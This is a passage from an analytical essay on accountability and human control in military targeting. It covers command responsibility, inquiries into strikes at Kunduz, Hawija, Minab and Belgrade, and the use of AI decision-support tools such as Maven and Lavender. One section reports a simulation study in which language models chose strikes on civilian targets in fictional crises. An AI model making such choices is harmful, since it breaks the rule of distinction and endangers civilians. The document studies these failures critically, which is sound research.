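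Between them, these four people knew enough to foresee the deaths. But none of them individually knew that the attack would cause excessive harm, so none of them committed the war crime. A court cannot convict the commander by combining what the analyst knew with what the planner knew. The analyst or the planner may have been careless, but carelessness is generally not enough to convict someone of this crime.

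Autonomous weapons would add designers and programmers to the chain. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) notes that states have not settled whether responsibility for using such a weapon lies with one person or several, or how individual contributions combine. It argues that people must be able to trace a weapon's effects to the humans involved, because otherwise nobody could assess responsibility. Tracing is necessary, but it would not solve the problem at the depot, because investigators could trace every fact to a named person and still find nobody guilty.

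A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The passengers' government could therefore argue that the attackers failed to do everything feasible to avoid the deaths, because one of the attackers' analysts knew about the buses. But the Kunduz victims gained little from state responsibility. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that individuals could not claim compensation directly under IHL, and that normally only their state could. Afghanistan was unlikely to make a claim because it had consented to ISAF's presence and its own commission had concluded that the strike weakened the Taliban.

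The court also held that German state liability law did not cover foreigners harmed in an armed conflict abroad. Even if it had, the state would still not have been liable, because Klein could not have known that civilians were there.

### Defining control through command responsibility

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes building accountability into the definition of meaningful human control over an autonomous weapon by defining it as whatever control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. Miller derives three requirements from this definition. Commanders must understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to their forces. They must be able to limit at least where and when it operates. They must also be able to investigate why it did something unexpected.

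Miller applies this to a tank-hunting weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. A commander might confine it to a stretch of road far from towns, at hours with little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander might need no-fire areas or a human supervisor. Where the enemy could jam the supervisor's link, the commander would have to decide in advance whether the weapon should carry on or stop if the link is lost.

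Critics object that nobody would be liable if a weapon did something nobody could have foreseen. Miller replies that this excuse works only once. The first accident may break no law, just as there may be no violation when a faulty guided bomb hits a house. But the commander must then investigate, and one who keeps using the weapon without fixing the problem can no longer call the next accident unforeseeable. Miller accepts that this argument holds only if investigators can find out why the software acted as it did.

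This helps with the problem of divided knowledge. An investigation after the depot strike would put the bus timetable, the hour of the attack and the risk of fire into one file. A commander who had read it could not plead ignorance if they then approved a noon attack on a similar depot. The investigation would come too late for the thirty passengers in the first strike, and it would help later only if someone passed the file to the commanders who need it.

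Miller is less convincing when he suggests that commanders may be criminally liable for failing to take the measures needed to prevent a weapon's inappropriate use of force, or for failing to investigate it afterwards. Command responsibility concerns crimes committed by subordinates. Corn, a scholar of military law, describes responsible command as the foundation of the doctrine and treats it as a relationship between a commander and subordinates. A machine cannot commit a crime, so when it hits a bus by mistake there may be no crime for which the commander could answer. Unless states created a new offence, prosecutors would have to show that the commander personally committed a crime, for example by sending the weapon into a town knowing that it would kill clearly excessive numbers of civilians.

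The claim that an accident is unforeseeable only once is also too optimistic, because a complicated system can fail in many ways and investigating one failure may not reveal the next. After the Patriot system shot down the Tornado, commanders changed their procedures, but the system then shot down an F/A-18 through a different chain of errors.

Kunduz shows another limit of Miller's test, although Miller did not write it for ordinary bombs. Klein chose the smallest bombs available, with delayed fuses to limit their effects, and decided exactly where and when they would fall. Several bodies investigated the strike afterwards. The strike therefore met all three of Miller's requirements for control over the weapon, but Klein was wrong about who was standing next to the tankers. Miller also says that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and not rely unreasonably on other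 people's assurances. For the safety of the villagers on the sandbank, that duty mattered far more than any of the three requirements.

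## Where are the critical decisions taken in real operations?

In the Kunduz tanker strike, one colonel made most of the important decisions in a single night. But most planned attacks first pass through several headquarters, and according to the UNIDIR framework, the critical decisions come well before anyone deploys a weapon. Inquiries into attacks that went wrong offer a rough test. If the framework is right, they should show that a different early decision would have prevented the harm, and that the people who released the weapons had little chance of noticing the mistake. The critical decision came late in any attack where a crew or local commander had good reason to stop and went ahead anyway.

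The bombing of a factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015 and the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 mostly fit the claim. The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in October 2015 does not, because the planners had the right target and the people carrying out the mission attacked the wrong one.

### Hawija: a bomb factory near houses

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside also went off, and the blast wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died, while PAX's *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents* gives at least 85. At parliament's request, an independent commission led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager examined how the deaths came about and what the country should learn from them. The Dutch Ministry of Defence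 published an English version of the commission's findings as *Summary Report Commission-Sorgdrager* (2025).

The Netherlands had joined the American-led coalition against Islamic State and depended heavily on American intelligence about targets. According to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), the Americans assessed the attack and advised the Dutch that it was unlikely to cause civilian casualties at night. The Dutch red card holder at the coalition's air headquarters then approved the attack.

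Attacking an industrial area at night makes sense if the attacker's bombs are the main danger, because the workers have gone home, but much less sense if the target itself may explode, because people in nearby houses are asleep indoors. The standard damage estimate leaves out secondary explosions, so it could not show which danger was greater. In 2019 the Dutch defence ministry said the factory had contained far more explosives than anyone had known. But planners were attacking the site because people made bombs there, so they could see that there was a risk without knowing the amount.

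The red card holder was in the best position to catch the mistake. According to PAX, the commission's criticisms included limited access to information and limited sharing of it. A Dutch officer with only American information would probably miss whatever the American file left out. Still, refusing a target takes less information than approving one. The officer could have asked how much explosive the factory might hold and who lived close enough to be harmed if it exploded, and refused if nobody knew.

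The F-16 pilots had much less chance to intervene. Jeanine Hennis, then defence minister, told parliament that the pilot could have broken off the attack if there were concerns about the risks. According to DutchNews, the commission found that this was wrong, because the weapons were deployed "remotely" and the pilot had no say. Since F-16s carried the bombs, "remotely" presumably means that the aircraft released them from a distance. A pilot with full authority to abort would probably have bombed the factory anyway, because neither the explosives nor the sleeping residents were visible from the air.

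Information also did not get back up the chain. For years the government gave parliament incorrect information about the strike, so parliament could not judge whether the rules for such attacks needed to change. In late March 2025, two months after the Sorgdrager commission reported, the Dutch Ministry of Defence traced video that an aircraft had recorded the morning after the attack. A separate inquiry reconstructed what had happened to the video, partly to establish what the Dutch detachment commander had known when writing the after-action report. The commission reopened its investigation and delivered an addendum in January 2026, according to a letter from the ministry.

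That month the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in Iraq for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", as quoted in Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026). Bad intelligence was only part of the explanation, and the commission also criticised Dutch decision-making before, during and after the operation. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* describes the commission's findings as a series of systematic errors, with lessons both for the Dutch and for how coalitions handle intelligence. The most important error before the attack was at the operational level, where staff assessed the target and the Dutch accepted their assessment. Dutch dependence on American intelligence began earlier, with the terms on which the Netherlands joined the campaign.

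### Minab: a school marked as part of a naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children, and says this would be the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

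The United States has published no official finding, and the best account of its preliminary inquiry comes from people briefed on it who spoke to journalists. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the inquiry found that the United States had hit the school by mistake while attacking a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The school building had once belonged to the base, but satellite images and maps examined by the Associated Press (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) showed that it had since been fenced off and converted.

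The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still coded the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the outdated data to create coordinates for the missile. Citing two sources, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore gave much the same account for CNN in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

The error therefore began in target development, and vetting is meant to catch such errors. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images, which would have shown new walls and a separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one. Without it, reviewers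 who had only the old information had little reason to doubt the target.

Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (July 2026), reported the most serious allegation, that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

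If this is true, the decision to bypass the warnings was the critical one. It applied to many targets at once, as a cut-off value does, and the commanders who made it may never have looked at the file on the Minab base. They could have kept the requirement to verify and accepted a shorter list of targets on the first day. The crew that launched the missile could have done very little, since a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that other people supply and the school was far out of their sight.

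Someone may also have known that the site was a school. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says the military missed a note identifying it as one. It also describes flaws in the DIA's target database and delays in moving to a newer one. An American official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The mistake at Minab probably dates from the years before the war, and the UNIDIR framework does not cover the upkeep of target files in that period.

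### What is known about AI at Minab

American forces used AI widely in the Iran campaign, and people soon asked whether it had caused the strike on the school. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on the American target list and that there was confusion about why. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* records critics' claim that overreliance on AI had led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths in the campaign. But officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, and Semafor's sources blamed people.

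| Claim about Minab | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Preliminary military finding, reported by several outlets but not published |
| Old data marked the building as military | The same finding, described by people briefed on it |
| Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Reviewers never asked for an image comparison | Unknown |
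| AI selected the school or caused the mistake | Alleged by critics, without published evidence |

The officials and sources who play down AI's role may have reasons to protect a technology the Pentagon values. But their explanation is sufficient, because a wrong database entry can produce a wrong target without any AI. AI may still have contributed indirectly, for instance by making it possible to process targets faster than people could check them. To establish whether it did, investigators would have to publish the record of how the building got onto the list and who, or what, moved it forward at each step.

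The United States made a very similar mistake in 1999, long before it used AI of this kind. On 7 May, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. That July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his agency had nominated the target and had located it using an unsuitable map technique. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the military's databases still listed its old address, so a check for protected sites near the target found nothing. An intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but the attack went ahead. China never accepted that the strike was an accident.

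In both cases the records listed the wrong use for a building, and every later check that relied on those records repeated the mistake. More reviewers would have helped only if one of them had used a different source. At Minab this would have been easy, since public information showed a school there.

### After the strike on the school

The military usually assesses the damage from a notable strike in three phases. Cohen's sources said the first two phases were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, DIA analysts would normally examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered them to. Central Command had also restricted interviews with service members to a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

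One source suggested that senior leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment like the DIA's 2025 assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, which had contradicted the president's claims of success. Another American official disagreed and told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase. The investigating general, from outside Central Command, reportedly submitted a first version in April. By mid-July neither Congress nor the public had received it. A further investigation can be reasonable, but commanders cannot use the findings to correct their target files if they are not allowed to see them.

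Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This is persuasive if commanders did bypass the warnings, because a commander who has been told that a file is old can hardly claim not to have thought of checking it. Even then, such a failure would not by itself prove a war crime.

A decision in Washington a year earlier may also have mattered. Bryant, a former targeting specialist who had advised the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme, told ProPublica of wondering what might have gone differently. Staff who study civilian life around targets might well have found the school. But nobody has shown that the programme, at full strength, would have reviewed this building in time.

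### The Kunduz hospital: the right target on paper

The Taliban captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015, and American special forces helped Afghan troops retake it. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran a trauma hospital in the city and had given American and Afghan authorities the hospital's coordinates, most recently on 29 September. The hospital was on the American no-strike list. Early on 3 October, an American AC-130 gunship fired on the main building for about half an hour. The attack killed 42 people, including 24 patients and 14 staff members.

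General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, presented the main findings of the military investigation that November. Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016.

Afghan troops had asked for air support while they cleared an Afghan intelligence service building that they believed the Taliban held. It stood about 400 metres from the hospital. The American ground commander, who was at a police compound and could see neither building, had the correct coordinates for the intelligence building passed to the gunship.

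The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops who had reported contact with the enemy. Its crew therefore left without the normal briefing or the no-strike list. During the flight, an equipment failure cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages. The crew then believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a wider orbit, where their sensors were less accurate. When they entered the coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field. They searched nearby for a large building that matched the Afghans' description and found the hospital.

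| Who | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| MSF staff | Where the hospital was, and that they had told the military | That an attack was coming |
| American ground commander | The correct coordinates of the intended target | Which building the crew was looking at |
| Gunship crew | That the coordinates and the building did not match | That the building was a hospital |
| Headquarters at Bagram | The hospital's location, and the coordinates the crew was about to attack | That the two were the same place |

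The crew had a good chance to correct the mistake. When the gunship returned to its normal orbit, the coordinates matched the intelligence building, but the crew kept relying on the physical description and continued to watch the hospital. They saw no hostile activity there. The ground commander could have asked for a fuller description of what they saw, or withheld approval until someone resolved the mismatch.

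About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The firing began at 2.08. At 2.20 an officer at Bagram took a call from MSF reporting that the hospital was under attack, but headquarters staff did not realise the mistake until 2.37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

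This case challenges the claim that the critical decisions come early. The early steps had mostly worked, since the hospital was on the no-strike list and the gunship received the right coordinates. The crew made the decisive error at the fix step, when they settled on the wrong building, and the ground commander then approved the attack. The framework's defenders could reply that the crew had neither a briefing nor the no-strike list because the gunship took off early. But the mismatch between the coordinates and the building still gave the crew a warning.

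Headquarters had believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate protection. Six years earlier, a false report of contact with the enemy had also brought aircraft to the tanker strike near the same city. When a threat is said to be urgent, the decision can move down to the people who have the least time to check that claim.

Central Command concluded that the attack resulted from human errors, made worse by failures of procedure and equipment. It found that some of the people involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that none had known they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures, and nobody faced criminal charges.

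More time to decide does not necessarily prevent a mistaken attack. *A choking(?) engine of war* (Danielsson and Ljungkvist, 2022) recounts a 2010 attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, using the geographer Derek Gregory's account. A Predator drone crew in Nevada watched three vehicles for three hours, in contact with a controller for the special forces on the ground and with image analysts in Florida. During that time, the crew fitted what they saw to what they already believed. They called the vehicles a "convoy" and the adolescents in them "military-aged males", and they took praying as a sign of the Taliban. Helicopters then attacked and killed at least 23 people. The crew recognised the victims as civilians only afterwards.

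### Iraq in 2003: what speed did to the procedure

Danielsson and Ljungkvist, two researchers at the Swedish Defence University, studied the daily work of targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas inquiries usually reconstruct one disastrous attack. They chose this case because its detailed rules, advanced technology, many lawyers and initial list of about 900 targets made human choice seem hard to find. Some scholars had argued that this kind of targeting had become a bureaucratic process in which individual decisions practically disappeared.

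Because researchers cannot easily watch a war or read classified target files, Danielsson and Ljungkvist used press reports and published evaluations by armed forces, think tanks and scholars. Ljungkvist explains in the Swedish Defence University's *The human factor in wartime targeting processes* that many of the evaluations draw on interviews. The two researchers analysed this material using the philosopher Theodore Schatzki's theory, which treats a practice as a set of actions held together by skills, explicit rules, accepted aims and wider beliefs. They then asked whether people's actions kept the targeting process going as intended or put it under strain.

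Speed caused much of the strain. In some cases, forces destroyed a confirmed target within 12 minutes. The cell that matched aircraft to fixed targets could not keep up, so its staff worked around the clock instead of the planned 12 hours. This kept the process running and broke no rules, but other improvisations removed checks.

A senior legal adviser at the air operations centre said that forces attacked some emerging targets without prior legal review, especially when troops on the ground needed immediate air support. Nobody would normally wake the adviser at night for such a target. The adviser said it was impossible to review every flight because there were hundreds a day.

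Analysts could not assess damage as fast as aircraft dropped bombs, so staff began to assume which targets had been hit, based on mission reports and the weapons used. Aircraft sometimes attacked a target again unnecessarily. This matters for civilians as well as for efficiency, because commanders cannot learn much from a strike if they don't know its effects.

**Identification.** The rules of engagement required "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military one. They did not specify whether ground troops calling in air support or the pilot had the final say on identification, and army and air force lawyers interpreted the responsibility differently. The troops and the pilot could therefore each assume that the other was responsible for confirming the target. More care by either would not fully solve this, because the gap was in an order written at a higher level.

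Teams also competed for aircraft. Staff handling urgent targets could take over an aircraft already on its way to a planned target, which delayed or prevented other missions.

Aircrews had more influence than the 24-step chart suggests. Many regarded coming home with no bombs left as a sign of success. Some "went shopping for missions", moving between ground controllers in search of targets, and some pressed controllers for "dump targets" such as abandoned vehicles. This undermined the campaign's stated aim of choosing each target for its effect on the enemy.

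The Australians checked every target the Americans proposed, and on about forty missions their pilots refused to drop their bombs, often because of the risk to civilians. Squadron Leader Pudney told the Sydney Morning Herald that every pilot had refused at least once, and some as many as six times. Australian commanding officers sometimes prompted the refusals.

Each refusal was a critical decision because it settled whether an attack would go ahead. The pilots made these decisions at the end of the process, after other people had selected and approved the target. Australia's own rules of engagement and commanders who supported the pilots probably helped make this possible.

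Danielsson and Ljungkvist present these examples as illustrations, which cannot show how common each one was. The examples also depend on other people's accounts. The figure of forty refusals comes from a newspaper, and the evidence about night-time legal reviews comes from one adviser. Armed forces write evaluations mainly to improve their own performance, so these probably record delays and wasted bombs more reliably than unlawful or doubtful attacks. The study still gives good reason to distrust an official flow chart as a description of a fast campaign, because a step can remain in the doctrine after staff have stopped carrying it out.

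### Where the failures began

| Attack | Upstream | During execution | Between levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | The CIA put the target in the wrong place | No known error by the crew | An officer's doubts did not stop the attack |
| Hawija, 2015 | Planners underestimated what an explosion would do | The crew had little chance to see the danger | The Dutch relied on an American assessment |
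| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | The crew took off without a briefing or the no-strike list | The crew chose the wrong building and the ground commander approved the attack | Headquarters did not match the coordinates to its list |
| Minab, 2026 (preliminary) | Old data marked a school as military, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings | No known error by the launch crew | A note about the school reportedly went unnoticed |

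Three of the four attacks began with an upstream error that the crew could hardly have discovered. All three were against fixed targets, where the coordinates almost entirely determine what is hit. The Kunduz hospital was also a fixed target, but the crew found it by eye as information changed during the mission. The framework's claim therefore holds best for deliberate attacks on fixed targets and weakens as more of the identification happens during the mission. The Uruzgan strike on moving vehicles also fits this pattern.

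The last column is the hardest to assign to a level. At Belgrade and the Kunduz hospital, someone on the attackers' side had information that should have stopped the attack, and the same may be true of Minab. That information had to reach someone who could recognise what it meant and stop the attack. The people who held it did not need more authority over the weapon. A framework that lists decisions one by one can easily miss this, because the failure lies in what one office did not pass on to another.

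Four attacks are too few to show how errors are distributed, and they are not a fair sample. The Dutch Ministry of Defence says Dutch F-16s flew about 3,000 missions against Islamic State and used weapons more than 2,100 times. A national commission investigated Hawija because so many people died and because journalists and campaigners pursued the case. When an analyst removes a school from a target list, or a pilot refuses to bomb a doubtful building, nobody dies and there is usually no inquiry. The record therefore contains many more failed checks than successful ones.

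The bias may also favour the framework's claim. A mistaken attack on a large building often begins with a bad target file, and it leaves many witnesses and wreckage that satellites can photograph. A mistaken attack on a car on a rural road may leave a few dead and no outside witness, so investigators may never hear of it. Such an error would more often come from the people who identified the car during the mission.

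## What happens to human decisions when AI enters each level?

Armed forces have begun to use AI at every level of command, mostly to help people make decisions. An AI decision-support system might summarise a crisis for a general, propose a fuel depot as a target, or pick out a lorry in a drone's video. It affects the use of force by changing what people see, which options they consider and how much time they have, but it does not fire weapons itself.

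Computer programs have supported military decisions since the 1970s. Early ones relied on elaborate decision trees, while newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Someone checking a program with fixed rules knows that it always gives the same answer to the same input, but a learned system may classify an object as a missile because it resembles objects labelled "missile" in its training data. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a response to a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, says that learned systems are harder to predict and explain, and can fail in ways that testing did not reveal.

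| Level | What the software can do | What people formally still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Summarise a crisis, predict an opponent's moves, draft and compare plans | Whether to use force, and for what purpose |
| Operational | Find and rank targets, match them to weapons, estimate the damage | Which targets to approve, and on what conditions |
| Tactical | Detect and track people and vehicles, warn crews of threats | Whether this is the right target, and whether to fire |

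### From autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting

In 2018, Ekelhof proposed discussing "autonomous targeting", partly because of software of this kind. Critics of autonomous weapons usually ignored such software because it was unarmed and a person still made the final decision, but Ekelhof thought it could matter as much as the software in a weapon.

Ekelhof's main example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose first task was to label objects in drone video. Watching one drone's feed took at least three people, and the military could process only 10 to 15 percent of its footage. Analysts spent about 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. Automating those chores could give them more time to think.

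The labels a program applies could also influence the person viewing them. It might mark the same man with a rifle as "person", "combatant" or "hostile intent", and each successive label would bring the viewer closer to approving an attack. Ekelhof described a further step, in which software suggests specific targets, but knew of no military system that could yet analyse an enemy's whole supply chain or air defences and recommend what to attack.

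By 2026 American forces were using software to recommend and rank targets on a large scale, so Ekelhof was right to focus on targeting. Ekelhof also thought the technology could increase or reduce human control, depending on how armed forces introduced it, but its effect on control is still an open question.

The weaker part of the argument is its broad category of "autonomous technologies", which runs from simple calculators to learning systems. Wood and colleagues object to such groupings because criticism of one system may not apply to another. For example, an analyst can use a map to check a program's estimate of where a photograph was taken, but errors in a program's rating of how likely someone is to be a militant can be much harder to check.

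### Assessing a crisis and drafting plans

At the upper levels, staff can use language models to draft courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. One American programme, Thunderforge, went to a team that included Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft in March 2025. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that Thunderforge's designers want it to process large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and test courses of action in automated wargames. The first users were to be the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

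Suppose a hostile neighbour moves tanks towards the border and a planning system offers a general three plans: bomb the railway, disable it with a cyber attack, or send reinforcements. The general can choose one or reject all three, but may not consider waiting a day or telephoning the neighbour's army chief. The ICRC warns that having less time to decide matters at this level too, because how people respond to a machine's analysis could help to avoid a conflict or escalate it.

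Drinkall tested how language models choose between military options. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, in a crisis that lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

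| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets, which breaks the rule of distinction. They also chose more harmful strikes as the crisis went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from each strike on a dual-use or civilian target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

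The models still chose civilian strikes far less often than chance would predict. With six countries taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns, a simulation allowed up to 252 actions. A program choosing at random would pick a civilian strike one time in six, or 42 times per simulation, compared with 3.47 for the worst model. The violations were also concentrated in a few simulations. Gemini-2.5 made about 27 civilian strikes, all in five of its 30 simulations. A staff that tested such a model a few times could easily see no violations and conclude that it was safe.

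Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half its options were strikes. The study also did not compare the models with human players, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better. All three models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The difference between models is more useful. The odds of at least one civilian strike were about a tenth as high with Gemini-2.5 as with LLaMA-3.1, while the region made little difference. An official who chooses a model for a planning system may therefore affect which options commanders see years later, and the UNIDIR framework has no step for choosing a model.

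### Maven in the Iran campaign

Operational staffs used software to match weapons to targets well before the current systems. When Ekelhof wrote, American planners already had one program to calculate a weapon's likely effects and another, DCiDE, to estimate collateral damage. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, covers much more of the process. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports, and helps staff find and rank targets.

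American forces used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, says that Maven identified and prioritised targets, and that Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning. By the campaign's twelfth day, American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, as quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A colleague of his said that the number of Maven users had risen from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

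It is less clear how much Maven contributed to each strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. But the Reuters article it links to for this figure dates from 20 March, when the campaign was about half over. Stanley's statement that Maven "helped" could mean anything from choosing most of the targets to displaying a map.

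Officials have consistently said that humans approve attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot. At a Pentagon briefing during the later ceasefire, he said that "humans are always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that other commanders distinguish between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and AI that controls it.

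Critics mostly accept that a person gives the approval but doubt that it means much. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check whether targets were legitimate (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

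The pace of the campaign does not show whether people approved strikes in seconds. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. If each target took one person an hour to review, 43 people working eight-hour shifts could manage them all, and a force with 100,000 Maven users could assign several times that many. Cooper also said that AI could cut some "processes" from hours or days to seconds, but that claim is about handling data, not about how long a commander took to approve a strike. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) rejects the idea that people approved strikes in seconds.

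Careful review becomes much harder if armed forces use AI to save staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people each worked a twelve-hour shift to handle the Iran campaign's average daily load, they would have 42 minutes of staff time per target for all the analysis and the review. The official statements about Iran do not say how many people reviewed targets, how long they took or how many recommendations they rejected.

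Finding targets faster also doesn't settle whether striking them will achieve the strategic goal. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Cooper had told Washington the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. American air force doctrine warns against this kind of "blind target servicing", and software that finds targets quickly makes it easier to continue for longer.

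### Habsora and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about how people check AI recommendations come from the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. It reported in 2023 that the Israeli military used a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to propose buildings and facilities to bomb. The Conversation quotes +972 as saying that Habsora generated targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

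In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the same magazine on a second system, Lavender, which dealt with people. Utrecht University says that the article drew on the testimony of six intelligence officers. By their account, it worked roughly as follows:

1. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics the person shared with known militants.
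2. People with high scores became potential targets. At one point there were as many as 37,000 names on the list.
3. An officer checked each name, often only to confirm that the person was a man.
4. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family.

Longreads (2024) quotes Abraham as saying that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer described people as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target.

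At that rate, one check of every name would take:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could go through a list of 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days, and ten officers could do it in less than three. At an hour per name, the same list would occupy about 20 officers for a year. This is only an illustration, because the 20 seconds was one man's description of his own practice, and 37,000 was the list's peak size, not the number of people attacked.

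The officers also said that the military knew Lavender was only 90 percent accurate, according to Fortune (2024). This must mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants, because misjudging one in ten of Gaza's roughly two million people would have wrongly marked some 200,000, far more than the list contained. Confirming that a target was male would save a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss every wrongly marked man.

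If this account is accurate, someone also had to decide what score was high enough to put a person on the list. Lowering that threshold by a few points could add thousands of names at once. Like setting a casualty cut-off value, setting the threshold would be a critical decision that applied to people the decision-maker had never heard of. During the same period, the order that allowed up to 20 expected civilian deaths per strike made it easier to attack people on such a list in their homes.

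The Israeli military rejected this description. In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military says that it attacks only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

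The disagreement is partly about words. A database that combines intelligence on individuals can serve as a target list if officers treat it as one. Officers under pressure can also ignore an order to examine each target independently. So the reply does not disprove the officers' account, but the officers are unnamed and Fortune could not verify what they said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the Israeli military opens its systems to outsiders, but concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

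### Detecting and tracking during a mission

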